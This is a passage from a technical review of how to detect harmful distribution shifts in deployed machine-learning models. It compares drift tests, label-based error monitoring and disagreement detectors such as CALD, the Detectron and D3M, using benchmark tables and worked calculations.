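| KS, class probabilities | 61 | 94 | 88 | 89 | 81 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| KS, embeddings | 58 | 100 | 99 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| MMD | 91 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Classifier test | 70 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| GradNorm | 100 | 92 | 98 | 91 | 54 | 98 | 70 | 86 |
| GradOrth | 66 | 54 | 100 | 95 | 23 | 97 | 100 | 76 |
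| GAIA-Z | – | – | – | – | 41 | – | 59 | – |
| WeiPer | 34 | 45 | 26 | 21 | 89 | 62 | 73 | 50 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 100 | 19 | 46 | 100 | 71 | 100 | 100 | 77 |
| CALD with TabICL | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 71 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The first three detectors measure the model's confidence. The next four mainly measure how far inputs lie from the reference data, although ViM also uses confidence. The KS tests, MMD and the classifier test compare two samples. GradNorm, GradOrth and GAIA-Z use the model's gradients, and WeiPer adds random changes to the model's weights.

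MMD detected between 68% and 100% of harmful batches, but it also raised an alarm on every batch in five of the seven benign datasets, including Adult, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points. If half of all shifted batches were harmful, an MMD alarm would raise the probability that a batch was harmful from 50% to only 53%. The classifier test raised alarms slightly more often on benign shifts than on harmful ones. Both tests were correct that the inputs had changed, as they had in every dataset, but their alarms carried almost no information about accuracy.

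CALD briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict the model's own predictions on a new batch. It raises an alarm if this retraining worsens the model's fit to labelled reference examples less than usual. With TabICL, CALD had one of the highest average detection rates and raised fewer alarms on benign shifts than most other detectors. By the same calculation, a CALD alarm would raise the probability of harm to 69%, compared with 63% for an alarm based on the model's highest class probability, which requires no retraining. With TabPFN, CALD raised about as many alarms on benign shifts as that simpler measure but detected far fewer harmful batches.

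CALD raised alarms on nearly every batch from Bank and Diabetes with both models, and on every batch from Credit with TabPFN. With TabPFN, it missed 81% of batches from Camelyon17 and 54% from Waterbirds. Nguyen and colleagues use the density-ratio formula to explain the benign alarms. Accuracy depends only on how a shift changes the share of cases the model gets wrong, but CALD's statistic also responds to changes among the cases the model gets right.

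CALD's scores also call for caution because Nguyen and colleagues tuned its learning rate separately for each dataset and model, looking for the rate at which the difference between shifted and unshifted batches stabilized. A team setting up a monitor wouldn't have the shifted batches, and the method's guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover this tuning. Nguyen and colleagues do report that a fixed learning rate gives similar average detection.

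The choice of learning rate matters most for the benign results. In four of the five cases where CALD raised an alarm on 8% of benign batches or fewer, the two larger learning rates were unstable and the procedure fell back on the smallest. In those four cases, the statistic usually moved in the opposite direction from the one that triggers an alarm. On Adult, it separated the women's records from the men's perfectly, but in the direction the test ignores. All four reversals occurred on benign shifts, so the direction may carry useful information, or it may be a side effect of the small learning rate.

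### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines a naturally occurring shift in 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario, Canada. The pandemic made cloudy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, much more frequent, and reduced the number of patients who came in with other conditions.

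The researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods. They ran an MMD test on compressed images combined with the outputs of a model that looks for 14 findings. The test detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks an image with a given finding above one without it, stayed roughly level.

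Stable AUROC is weaker evidence of stable performance than it may seem. It measures only ranking, so it can stay the same even if all of a model's probabilities become too high. Kore and colleagues also averaged it over all 14 findings, which can hide a decline in one of them. When they artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings were more sensitive. COVID-19 was not one of the findings. The correct answers came from software that extracts findings from radiologists' reports, and the new disease may have affected those reports too.

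In other simulated shifts, AUROC again hardly changed, but the drift test's sensitivity varied widely. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected increases in inpatients or in patients over 65 only when they reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. An alarm from this test therefore does not reliably indicate even how much the patient population has changed.

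### Why an alarm on a benign shift can still be useful

Kore and colleagues nevertheless argue for monitoring inputs. If labels are slow or expensive to get, a hospital can use an alarm to decide when to pay for a new evaluation. The alarm is useful for this even if performance hasn't fallen, as long as it comes when the old evaluation has become less reliable.

A shift can also make an ongoing evaluation misleading. Suppose the company with three segments checks 1,000 customers a month, always selecting 500 from A, 300 from B and 200 from C. If the customer mix shifts to 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, actual error rises to 11%, but the monthly check still gives about 9%. A drift alarm on the segment shares would prompt the company to change the sample or reweight the results. Software-generated labels have a similar weakness, because the shift may also affect the labelling software.

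The strongest reason to investigate is that a team may know very little about the model's errors on inputs that used to be rare. Suppose a segment supplied 10 of the 1,000 customers in the validation data, and the model made no mistakes on them. The segment's true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This uncertainty hardly mattered when the segment was 1% of customers, but if the segment grows to 40%, its errors could add about 10 percentage points to the overall error rate. The shift may be harmless, but the validation data are no longer enough to show that.

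Accuracy can also rise while a model gets worse at what its users need. If 10% of a group have high incomes, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is 90% accurate and never finds a high earner. A benchmark based on accuracy would count a shift towards such a group as benign.

These arguments support labelling some new cases after an alarm, but not retraining or withdrawing the model because of the alarm alone. They are also much weaker when a team can quickly get reliable labels for a representative sample. Kore and colleagues accept that drift detection adds nothing to safety in that case, although it can still help explain a change in performance or show which new populations the model works for.

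## When performance falls and inputs look unchanged

A model's error can rise without any change in its inputs. In the three-segment example, suppose the shares stay at 50/30/20 while the error rate in segment B rises from 5% to 35%. This could happen if a competitor makes customers in B a better offer: the same kinds of customers arrive as before, but more of them leave, and the model still predicts that they will stay. All that remains of the error identity is its second sum,

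0.30 × (35% − 5%) = 9 points,

so overall error doubles from 9% to 18%. The true PSI, KL divergence and MMD between the input distributions are all zero.

### Why no test on inputs can detect a pure concept shift

Imagine two worlds in which the inputs come from p both before and after deployment. In World 1, P(Y|X) stays the same. In World 2, P(Y|X) changes after deployment and error doubles. A drift test computes a statistic T from the reference and deployment inputs, and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold c. The inputs have the same joint distribution in both worlds. T depends only on them, so it has the same distribution in both worlds too, and

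P(T > c in World 2) = P(T > c in World 1).

The left side is the test's power to detect the change in World 2. The right side is its false-alarm rate, because nothing has changed in World 1. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore raises an alarm 5% of the time when the error has doubled, whether it uses a hundred inputs or a billion.

The argument holds however the test computes T. It covers tests on embeddings, class probabilities and confidence scores, because a fixed model calculates these from the inputs. It also covers permutation tests, whose random shuffles don't depend on outcomes, and monitors such as CUSUM that accumulate evidence over time. But it requires the whole stream of inputs to have the same distribution in both worlds. If each input looks normal but similar inputs start to arrive in clusters, the stream's distribution has changed and a suitable test could detect it.

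Researchers have long known about this limit. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, examined when a change is detectable if labels arrive late. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021), an industry research report, calls unsupervised detection of concept shift impossible, because only labels can confirm a change in P(Y|X). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same point and reports an experiment that changed only P(Y|X). Every label-free metric stayed exactly the same, in every window and in both application domains. This result tests the software more than the theory, since identical inputs must produce identical metrics.

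Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a version for inputs that change slightly. It uses the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An alarm is an event, so its probability can differ between the two worlds by at most δ, where δ is the distance between the distributions of the whole sample. Therefore

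power ≤ false-alarm rate + δ.

Solozobov, for example, describes payment fraudsters who change their methods while preserving the statistical profile of legitimate payments. The inputs do change a little, because the old kind of fraudulent payment disappears. If fraud makes up one payment in 10,000, δ is at most 0.0001 for a single payment and at most 0.1 for a sample of 1,000. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, no test on 1,000 payments can have more than 15% power against this change. With a million payments, the limit no longer rules out detection, but the test would still have to detect the disappearance of about 100 payments.

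### An experiment with fixed inputs

Pullu and colleagues ran drift tests on 20 artificial data streams from a public collection. The rule that links inputs to classes changes at three points in each stream, while the distribution of the inputs stays the same by construction. The streams belong to five families, which differ in how they generate inputs and classes. The researchers compared the first half of each stream with the second. The table gives the share of streams in which each method reported a change:

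| Method | SEA | SINE | STAGGER | MIXED | Random Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, KL, Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared, one feature at a time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| KS test on each column, including the class | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Kernel and projection tests on all columns, including the class | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The measures in the first row detected nothing in four families, as the two-world argument predicts. They detected a difference in the Random Tree family only because of a fault in its generator. At each change, the generator rescales the column that encodes the class, which even single-column measures can detect.

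The kernel and projection tests succeeded because they included the true class as a column and so compared P(X, Y), which differs between the two worlds. Tests that compare each column separately can miss a change in how inputs and classes are paired, just as they can miss a change in how two inputs are paired.

The KS results fit this explanation. The inputs were fixed in SEA and STAGGER, so the KS tests probably detected a change in how common each class was. They detected nothing in SINE and MIXED, which suggests that the change there was mainly in how classes and inputs were paired. Pullu and colleagues caution that they did not run tests on the inputs alone, the classes alone or shuffled classes, which would show what the kernel tests responded to.

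They recommend adding a column for the outcome or the model's prediction when either is available. Only the outcome column helps detect a pure concept shift, because the model computes its predictions from the inputs, whose distribution hasn't changed.

Even with labels, some concept shifts can't be detected, as the weak changes in the Trendyol benchmark showed. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) also points out that P(Y|X) can't be observed directly in a real stream. Detectors usually infer a change from a classifier's performance, so their results depend on the classifier. This dependence is a drawback for studying drift itself, but it suits a team that mainly wants to know whether its own model still works.

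Concept shift can also lower error. If customers in segment C become more predictable and the error rate there falls from 25% to 10%, P(Y|X) has changed and, by the error identity, overall error drops from 9% to 6%. This contradicts the claim in Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' report that a change in P(Y|X) always lowers performance.

### Small input shifts that do harm

More data can help an input test detect a small but damaging input shift, though not a pure concept shift. When the segment shares move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, error rises from 9% to 11%, but PSI is only about 0.06, which counts as no substantial change under the usual rule of thumb. With 1,000 customers in each sample, a threshold adjusted for sample size would detect this shift almost every time, so the miss is due to the usual cut-off.

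How much a model's error rate can rise before PSI reaches a cut-off depends on how concentrated its errors are. In the three-segment example, error rates range only from 5% to 25%. Suppose instead that a model is always right on 91% of inputs and always wrong on the other 9%. If the inputs it gets wrong grow to 16% of the total, its error rate also rises from 9% to 16%, but PSI is only 0.05.

A test on the share of difficult inputs would need only about 350 inputs in each sample to detect the rise from 9% to 16% with 80% power, but the team would have to know which inputs are difficult. It could use the labelled reference sample to group inputs by error rate, then monitor the size of each group. A PSI calculated on age or income could be close to zero if difficult inputs are equally common at every age and income.

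Overall error can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose the model's error rate rises from 5% to 55% for a group that makes up 2% of customers, and nothing else changes. Overall error rises by only one point, from 9% to 10%. A team that tolerates a two-point rise would accept this, even though the model is now wrong about most of the group. No input test can detect the change, and a test on overall error would need about 13,500 labelled customers from each period for 80% power. If the team thought to test the group separately, it would need fewer than 20 labelled customers from the group in each period.

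### Causes that the inputs do not record

Concept shift often has a cause that somebody could have measured. Suppose a lender's model uses income but not the industry an applicant works in. At every income level, 10% of applicants work in a declining industry and default 30% of the time, while the others default 4% of the time. The default rate at each income is

0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 4% = 6.6%.

If the industry's share rises to 40% at every income level, the default rate becomes 14.4%. Incomes have the same distribution as before, so a test on income has no power against the change. In general, if C is the unrecorded cause,

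P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, c) P(c|X),

where the sum runs over the values of C. P(Y|X) can change because P(c|X) does, even if people with the same X and the same C behave as they always did.

If the lender records the industry, the same event becomes a covariate shift. A test on the industry column would need only about 40 applicants in each sample to detect the change with 80% power. Whether a change counts as concept shift therefore depends partly on which columns the lender records.

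An example from Cloudera Fast Forward Labs shows how easy it is to overlook a change in the inputs. A clothing company recommends products to a customer in the tropics, who then moves to Alaska and needs warm clothes instead of light ones. Cloudera's report describes this as a concept shift with no change in the inputs, but it also lists the customer's location among the inputs. If the company updates the address, the inputs have changed, so the description holds only if the company doesn't know about the move.

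A drift test can include columns that the model doesn't use. The lender could monitor applicants' industries even if it had good reasons to keep industry out of its model. Monitoring extra columns makes some concept shifts detectable without labels, but only those whose causes the team has thought of and can measure. The extra columns may also change in ways that don't affect the outcome.

In financial markets, the causes of a fall in performance can be hard to record. Sanderink studied a model that ranks up to 100 US stocks by expected return. Over the development period, the typical correlation between the predicted and actual order of 90-day returns was about 0.21. The yearly average fell to about −0.07 in 2021, when enthusiasm for "meme stocks" disrupted the market, and was close to zero in 2024.

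Market volatility, a common warning signal, did not help identify the model's bad days. Its AUROC was 0.45 over the full period, slightly worse than chance. An index based mainly on how well recent predictions had turned out reached 0.72, although each outcome was known only after 20 trading days. These figures come from a single researcher's simulation on historical data. They don't rule out a change in the distribution of the model's inputs, so this may not have been a pure concept shift.

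### How common concept shift is

The most direct evidence comes from census and traffic data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on another. They then split each loss of accuracy into a part due to the inputs and a part due to P(Y|X), using the shared-population method of Cai and colleagues. They looked at 169 pairs of datasets in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, the change in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the loss, and in 70% it accounted for more than 60%. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for the share of pairs in which P(Y|X) was the main cause.)

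The next table shows the examples that they examined most closely:

| Data | Trained on | Tested on | Loss of accuracy | Share of loss due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York | Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
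| Traffic accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income, artificial shift in age | Mostly younger people | Mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% |

Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that concept shift is common in tabular data because important causes of the outcome are missing from it. A census record, for example, doesn't include the local economic and political conditions that affect what a person with a given job and education earns. They expect large concept shifts to be less common in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to determine the label, as a photograph of a dog does in any country.

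The harm was also uneven. The relation between personal traits and income differed between California and Puerto Rico, most of all for college-educated people in business and education jobs.

These results are strong evidence that concept shift causes many failures when a model moves to a new place. They are much weaker evidence about how often a drift test would miss a failure, for two reasons. First, a change in P(Y|X) can lower performance while the inputs also shift a lot. The recorded traits of Californians and Puerto Ricans differ too, so a drift test would very probably raise an alarm even though the input shift caused only a small part of the performance loss.

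Second, most of the pairs compare places, while a monitor usually compares periods. In the table's only comparison over time, 13% of the loss is attributed to concept shift, and Liu, Wang and colleagues found that input shifts were prominent only over time. One comparison can't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to apply the 87% figure to a model that stays in one place. The figure also describes only pairs with a large loss of accuracy, many of which share training data.

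Later work adds evidence but doesn't resolve these problems. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, revised 2025), a version of the same study by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. It again finds that concept shifts are the most prevalent, and that algorithms designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 shifts between places in three census datasets and also attributes the prevalence of concept shift in tables to missing variables. Monitoring teams most need a similar count for models that stay in one place for months or years, including cases in which accuracy hardly changed.

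### When inputs do carry information about error

Concept shifts often come with input shifts, which a drift test can detect. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) notes that a change in P(X|Y) often changes P(X) as well. The COVID-19 pandemic probably caused both kinds of shift. According to Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, the accuracy of Instacart's model for predicting whether a shop has a product in stock fell from 93% to 61% when customers began to stockpile. Stockpiling changed what people bought as well as how quickly shelves emptied, so a test on purchase data could have raised an alarm.

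The more often the two kinds of shift coincide, the more reassurance a team can take from the absence of an alarm. Suppose a model's error exceeds the tolerance in 10% of months, and the monitor raises an alarm in 20% of the other months. If it also raises an alarm in 70% of the bad months, a month without an alarm has a 4% chance of being bad. If it raises an alarm in 20% of the bad months, that chance is 10%, the same as for any month, so the monitor provides no information about error.

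A team can estimate the detection rate from past declines once the labels have arrived, but it will usually have only a few declines to use. Even if all five past declines came with an alarm, the true rate could be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level. Past declines are an even weaker guide when someone is trying to avoid detection. A spammer who replaces blocked words changes the inputs, but a fraudster who copies ordinary payments leaves far less for an input test to detect.

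With stronger assumptions, a team can calculate error from inputs. Under covariate shift, the error rate for each kind of input stays the same, so the team only has to estimate the new mix of inputs. Under label shift, the error rate for each outcome stays the same, so the team only has to estimate the new mix of outcomes, as in the pneumonia example.

Sanderink sets out conditions for a more flexible approach, in which a second model predicts the first model's error on each input and the monitor averages these predictions. The average follows the true error if three conditions hold:

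- The shift changes the distribution of the inputs.
- The second model's predictions remain correct on average after the shift, apart from a constant offset.
- The inputs are nearly independent of one another, so that averaging many predictions removes most of the noise.

Artificially corrupting a photograph usually changes how it looks and makes it harder to classify, but leaves its correct label the same. A blurred picture of a cat still shows a cat. With 10,000 images from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the averaged predictions detected the shift with an AUROC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed only the labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.5, no better than chance.

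On the stock data, the averaged predictions identified the ranking model's bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55. Dependence between stocks and changes in how inputs relate to returns may both contribute to this. If the predictions for 84 stocks have an average correlation of 0.3, their mean is about as precise as the mean of three independent predictions, and adding more stocks hardly improves its precision.

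Input data can't confirm the assumptions about outcomes, because the same inputs can occur with different outcomes. For example, when the segment shares move to 40/30/30, overall error is 11% if the error rate within each segment stays the same, but 14% if the rate in segment C rises to 35%. To tell which case applies, a team needs outcomes or outside knowledge of why the inputs changed.

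## Finding out whether a shift is harmful

The most direct way to check whether a model's error has risen is to get the correct outcomes for a random sample of recent cases and count the mistakes. A few hundred cases are often enough.

### How many labels a check needs

Suppose a model was right 90% of the time in the reference period, and a team wants to detect a fall to 85%. The team tests whether the error rate is still 10%, with a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and 80% power. Among n labelled cases, the share of mistakes has a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90/n) = 0.300/√n if accuracy is still 90%, and √(0.15 × 0.85/n) = 0.357/√n if it has fallen to 85%.

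A normal variable exceeds its mean by 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the alarm threshold lies that far above 10%. For 80% power, the threshold also has to lie 0.842 standard deviations below 15%. The two distances together must fit into the gap of 5 points:

0.05 = (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / √n.

This gives √n = 0.794/0.05 = 15.9, and n is about 250. The test reports a fall if the model gets more than about 13% of the cases wrong. Smaller falls take far more labels:

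| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,500 |
| 89% | 5,700 |

The calculation treats the old accuracy of 90% as known. If the team has to estimate it from a labelled reference sample the same size as the new one, the team needs about 540 cases in each. The number also rises if the team tolerates some increase in error. Showing that error exceeds a tolerated 12% when it is really 15% takes about 775 cases.

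The cases a team labels must be drawn at random. A fraud team usually learns whether a payment was fraudulent only when its model flagged the payment or a customer disputed it, and neither group represents the rest. A team may deliberately label more cases from a small or risky group, but it must then weight the results by each group's share of the inputs.

While a lender waits for outcomes, it can use early signs, such as a missed first instalment, as long as it uses older loans to check how well those signs predict default. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* mentions that the payment company Stripe uses disputes as early evidence that a fraud model is deteriorating.

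### After an alarm, and between alarms

A team that receives a drift alarm can work through four steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Rule out data faults. Run stored raw records from the reference period through the current software. The records haven't changed, so if the resulting inputs differ from the old ones, the software is responsible. Counts of missing values and zeros can reveal faults further upstream, such as a broken sensor.
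2. Locate the shift. Find the features or groups that changed most, and look for an event that explains them, such as a new product or a new supplier of data.
3. Estimate the effect on error, with labels if possible.
4. Decide whether to keep, repair, retrain or withdraw the model.

The third step is needed even when the test result looks decisive. *Label-Free Detection* cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

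Teams should also keep labelling when there is no alarm, because a drift test cannot detect a pure concept shift. If the team above labels 250 randomly chosen inputs a month, it has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% in the first month and a 96% chance within two. If accuracy stays at 90%, it gets a false alarm about once every 20 months.

### Monitoring error as labels arrive

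When labels arrive a few at a time, a team will want to check the error rate after each new batch. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced sequential risk monitoring for this purpose in 2022. "Risk" means average loss, which is the error rate if each mistake counts as 1 and each correct prediction as 0.

The monitor computes an upper bound U on the error rate in the reference period. After each batch, it also computes a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment. L uses an always-valid method, so the team can check it as often as it likes. The monitor raises an alarm when

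L > U + tolerance.

The probability that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities. Neither bound requires assumptions about how the inputs or outcomes shift, but the labelled cases must be drawn at random.

U can be the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where δ is the probability that the bound fails and n is the number of labelled reference cases. With an observed error rate of 10%, 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, U is 13.9%. If the tolerance is 5 points, L has to exceed 18.9%. With 10,000 reference cases, L has to exceed only 16.2%.

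Because the monitor averages error over the whole period since deployment, a long stretch of low error delays the alarm. If error is 10% for 200 steps and then doubles, the average takes another 200 steps to reach 15%, even with unlimited labels at each step. Restarting the monitor periodically shortens this delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by adding a second model that guesses the labels of unlabelled cases. The deployed model's synthetic error is the share of its answers that differ from these guesses. The labelled cases show how far the synthetic error is from the truth:

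estimated error = synthetic error on unlabelled cases + (true error − synthetic error) on labelled cases.

Suppose the synthetic error is 8% on 3,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 labelled cases, the synthetic error is 7% and the true error is 12%, a difference of 5 percentage points. Adding that difference to the 8% gives an estimated true error of 13%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the guesses are, because both groups of cases come from the same distribution and the systematic part of the guessing error cancels. Bad guesses can still add noise, so the method multiplies both synthetic terms by a weight set from recent data. If true and synthetic mistakes have a correlation of 0.7 and there are 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, the best weight cuts the variance by 46%, about the same reduction as having 1.85 times as many labels.

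Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In an image task, they gradually added noise to the pictures, and the true error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only version at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the experiment.

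Another experiment monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions. From step 200, the questions were ones that a larger model had failed. The true average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the second model's guesses and step 530 without them. With an adaptive weight, better guesses shortened the average time to alarm from 509 steps with the weakest of five labelling models to 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

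These savings are modest. The alarm at step 500 came after 300 labelled answers from the harder period, and the settings allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%. A stricter limit on false alarms would delay the alarm further.

### Tests that try to contradict the model

Disagreement tests check for signs of error without using labels. They check whether another model could fit the training data just as well and still give different answers on the new inputs. If so, the training data don't determine the right answers for those inputs, and the deployed model's answers may be unreliable.

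Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called the Detectron. It works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed model. Reward it for correct labels on the training data and for contradicting the deployed model on the new inputs.
2. Give each contradiction a weight of 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of new inputs. Contradicting the deployed model on all of them is then worth less than one extra correct answer on the training data.
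3. Remove the inputs on which the new classifier disagreed, train another one on the rest, and continue up to a limit of five classifiers. Record the share of inputs on which any of them disagreed.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 samples of unshifted inputs, and raise an alarm if the share for the new inputs exceeds 95% of those results.

A second version compares the entropy of the classifiers' predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. The following table gives the percentage of samples in which each test detected the shift, with 10 and with 50 inputs per sample. The shifts are a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 images, tissue images from a different hospital, and heart patients from different hospitals:

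| Test | Images, 10 | Images, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 | 24 | 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 45 | 100 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24 | 5 | 42 | 69 | 9 | 27 |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 | 15 | 98 |
| KS tests on class probabilities | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 | 13 | 46 |

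The Detectron has a large advantage with 10 inputs, but all three shifts in the experiment reduced accuracy substantially, so the results don't show whether the test also flags benign shifts. It might, because several classifiers can fit the training data and disagree on a new input even when the deployed model is right. The test can also miss a harmful shift if the model type is too simple, because such a classifier may be unable to change its answers even where they are wrong.

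The Detectron needs the original training data and several rounds of training for every check. D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, removes both requirements. It gives the deployed model a Bayesian last layer, which produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. For each batch, D3M draws many sets of alternative predictions from these ranges. It records how often each set differs from the model's ordinary predictions and keeps the highest rate. If that rate is above 95% of the rates from unshifted batches, D3M raises an alarm.

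D3M draws predictions without retraining, so it can run on small devices, but a team has to train its model with the special layer from the start. The proof that D3M detects harmful shifts and raises no alarm for benign ones holds only under assumptions about the shift. The paper reports competitive detection rates on the kinds of data used to test the Detectron and on hospital records, where the model predicted whether patients would die within 14 days.

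D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) is also closer to a measure of confidence than its name implies. It draws alternatives separately for each input, so in the basic version the expected rate of disagreement is one minus the model's average confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class. A model that stays confident when it is wrong would produce little disagreement. D3M adds a temperature setting that spreads the alternatives out, but this doesn't identify which inputs the model gets wrong.

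### How CALD works

CALD, the detector from Nguyen and colleagues, adapts the idea to prior-fitted networks. It adjusts only the decoder, the last layers that turn internal features into class probabilities. Each check requires 128 unlabelled new inputs and an "anchor" set of 128 labelled reference examples.

CALD records the model's predictions on the batch and then adjusts a copy of the decoder for 50 small steps, minimizing

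anchor loss + disagreement loss.

The anchor loss is low when the decoder gives high probability to the anchors' true labels. The disagreement loss is low when the decoder gives high probability to classes other than the ones the model originally predicted for the batch.

If the batch resembles the reference data, these two goals conflict. An adjustment that reverses a prediction on the batch also tends to spoil the predictions on similar anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is unlike the reference data, the decoder's predictions on it can change with little effect on the anchors, and the anchor loss falls further. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the final anchor loss is unusually low compared with the losses for 50 unshifted batches. If the settings are fixed in advance, its false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%.

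The detector does seem to depend on the conflict between the two goals. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the disagreement loss, CALD could no longer distinguish shifted from unshifted batches. However, their proof that the anchor loss drops when the data shifts applies only to extreme shifts, and the condition it requires held on none of the ten datasets they checked. Each check took 8.4 seconds with TabPFN on a powerful graphics processor, compared with less than a second for the simpler detectors. Running ten steps instead of 50 gave nearly the same result on most datasets.

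Since CALD often raised alarms on benign shifts, Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a confidence gate. It computes

confidence drop = average probability of the true label on reference data − average confidence on the batch.

The combined detector raises an alarm only if the anchor loss is unusually low and the confidence drop exceeds a threshold. The next table shows average results for TabPFN on seven benign and eight harmful shifts, with CALD's learning rate fixed. The middle row averages the results that Nguyen and colleagues report for each dataset.

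| Rule for raising an alarm | Silent on benign shifts | Detected harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor loss only | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence drop only | 76% | 97% |
| Both | 83% | 77% |

The gate increased the share of benign shifts that raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, and reduced detection of harmful shifts only slightly. It removed every false alarm on the diabetes data but none on the bank data, where the model's confidence dropped a lot although its accuracy fell only slightly.

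The middle row raises doubts about whether CALD is needed. If half of all shifted batches were harmful, an alarm from the combined rule would indicate harm 82% of the time, compared with 80% for the confidence drop alone. The simpler rule also detects far more of the harmful shifts and requires no fine-tuning. On this evidence, a team could reasonably start with the confidence drop and treat CALD as an optional second check.

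The gate would fail if the model were overconfident, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the average probability of the true label is 88% on reference data, and accuracy on a new batch falls to 70%. If average confidence also falls to 70%, the drop is 18 points and the gate lets the alarm through. But if average confidence is still 87%, the drop is only one point and the gate blocks a correct alarm.

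### Estimating error from confidence or with a second model

A model's average confidence can also be used as a direct estimate of its accuracy. If a model is 95%, 80% and 65% confident in three predictions, its estimated accuracy on such predictions is 80%. The estimate is correct if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

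Calibration on reference data doesn't guarantee calibration after a shift, even if P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a model is 80% confident about two equally large groups of customers, but is right about 90% of one group and 70% of the other. Overall it is calibrated. If only customers from the second group arrive, accuracy falls to 70%, but the accuracy estimated from the model's confidence is still 80%. To stay calibrated under any covariate shift, the model has to be calibrated for every kind of input, which is a much stronger requirement than being calibrated overall.

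Ginsberg and colleagues cite a large 2019 comparison in which uncertainty estimates became less reliable as covariate shift increased, regardless of the method. The estimates are therefore most likely to fail under large shifts, when a team most needs them. *Label-Free Detection* also lists confident wrong predictions as the errors that confidence monitoring misses.

A team can also train a second model on labelled reference data to predict the first model's error on each input. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) tracks the share of inputs whose predicted error is above a chosen cut-off, rather than the average predicted error. The average is accurate only if the predicted errors are the right size. With a cut-off, the second model only has to separate the worst inputs from the rest.

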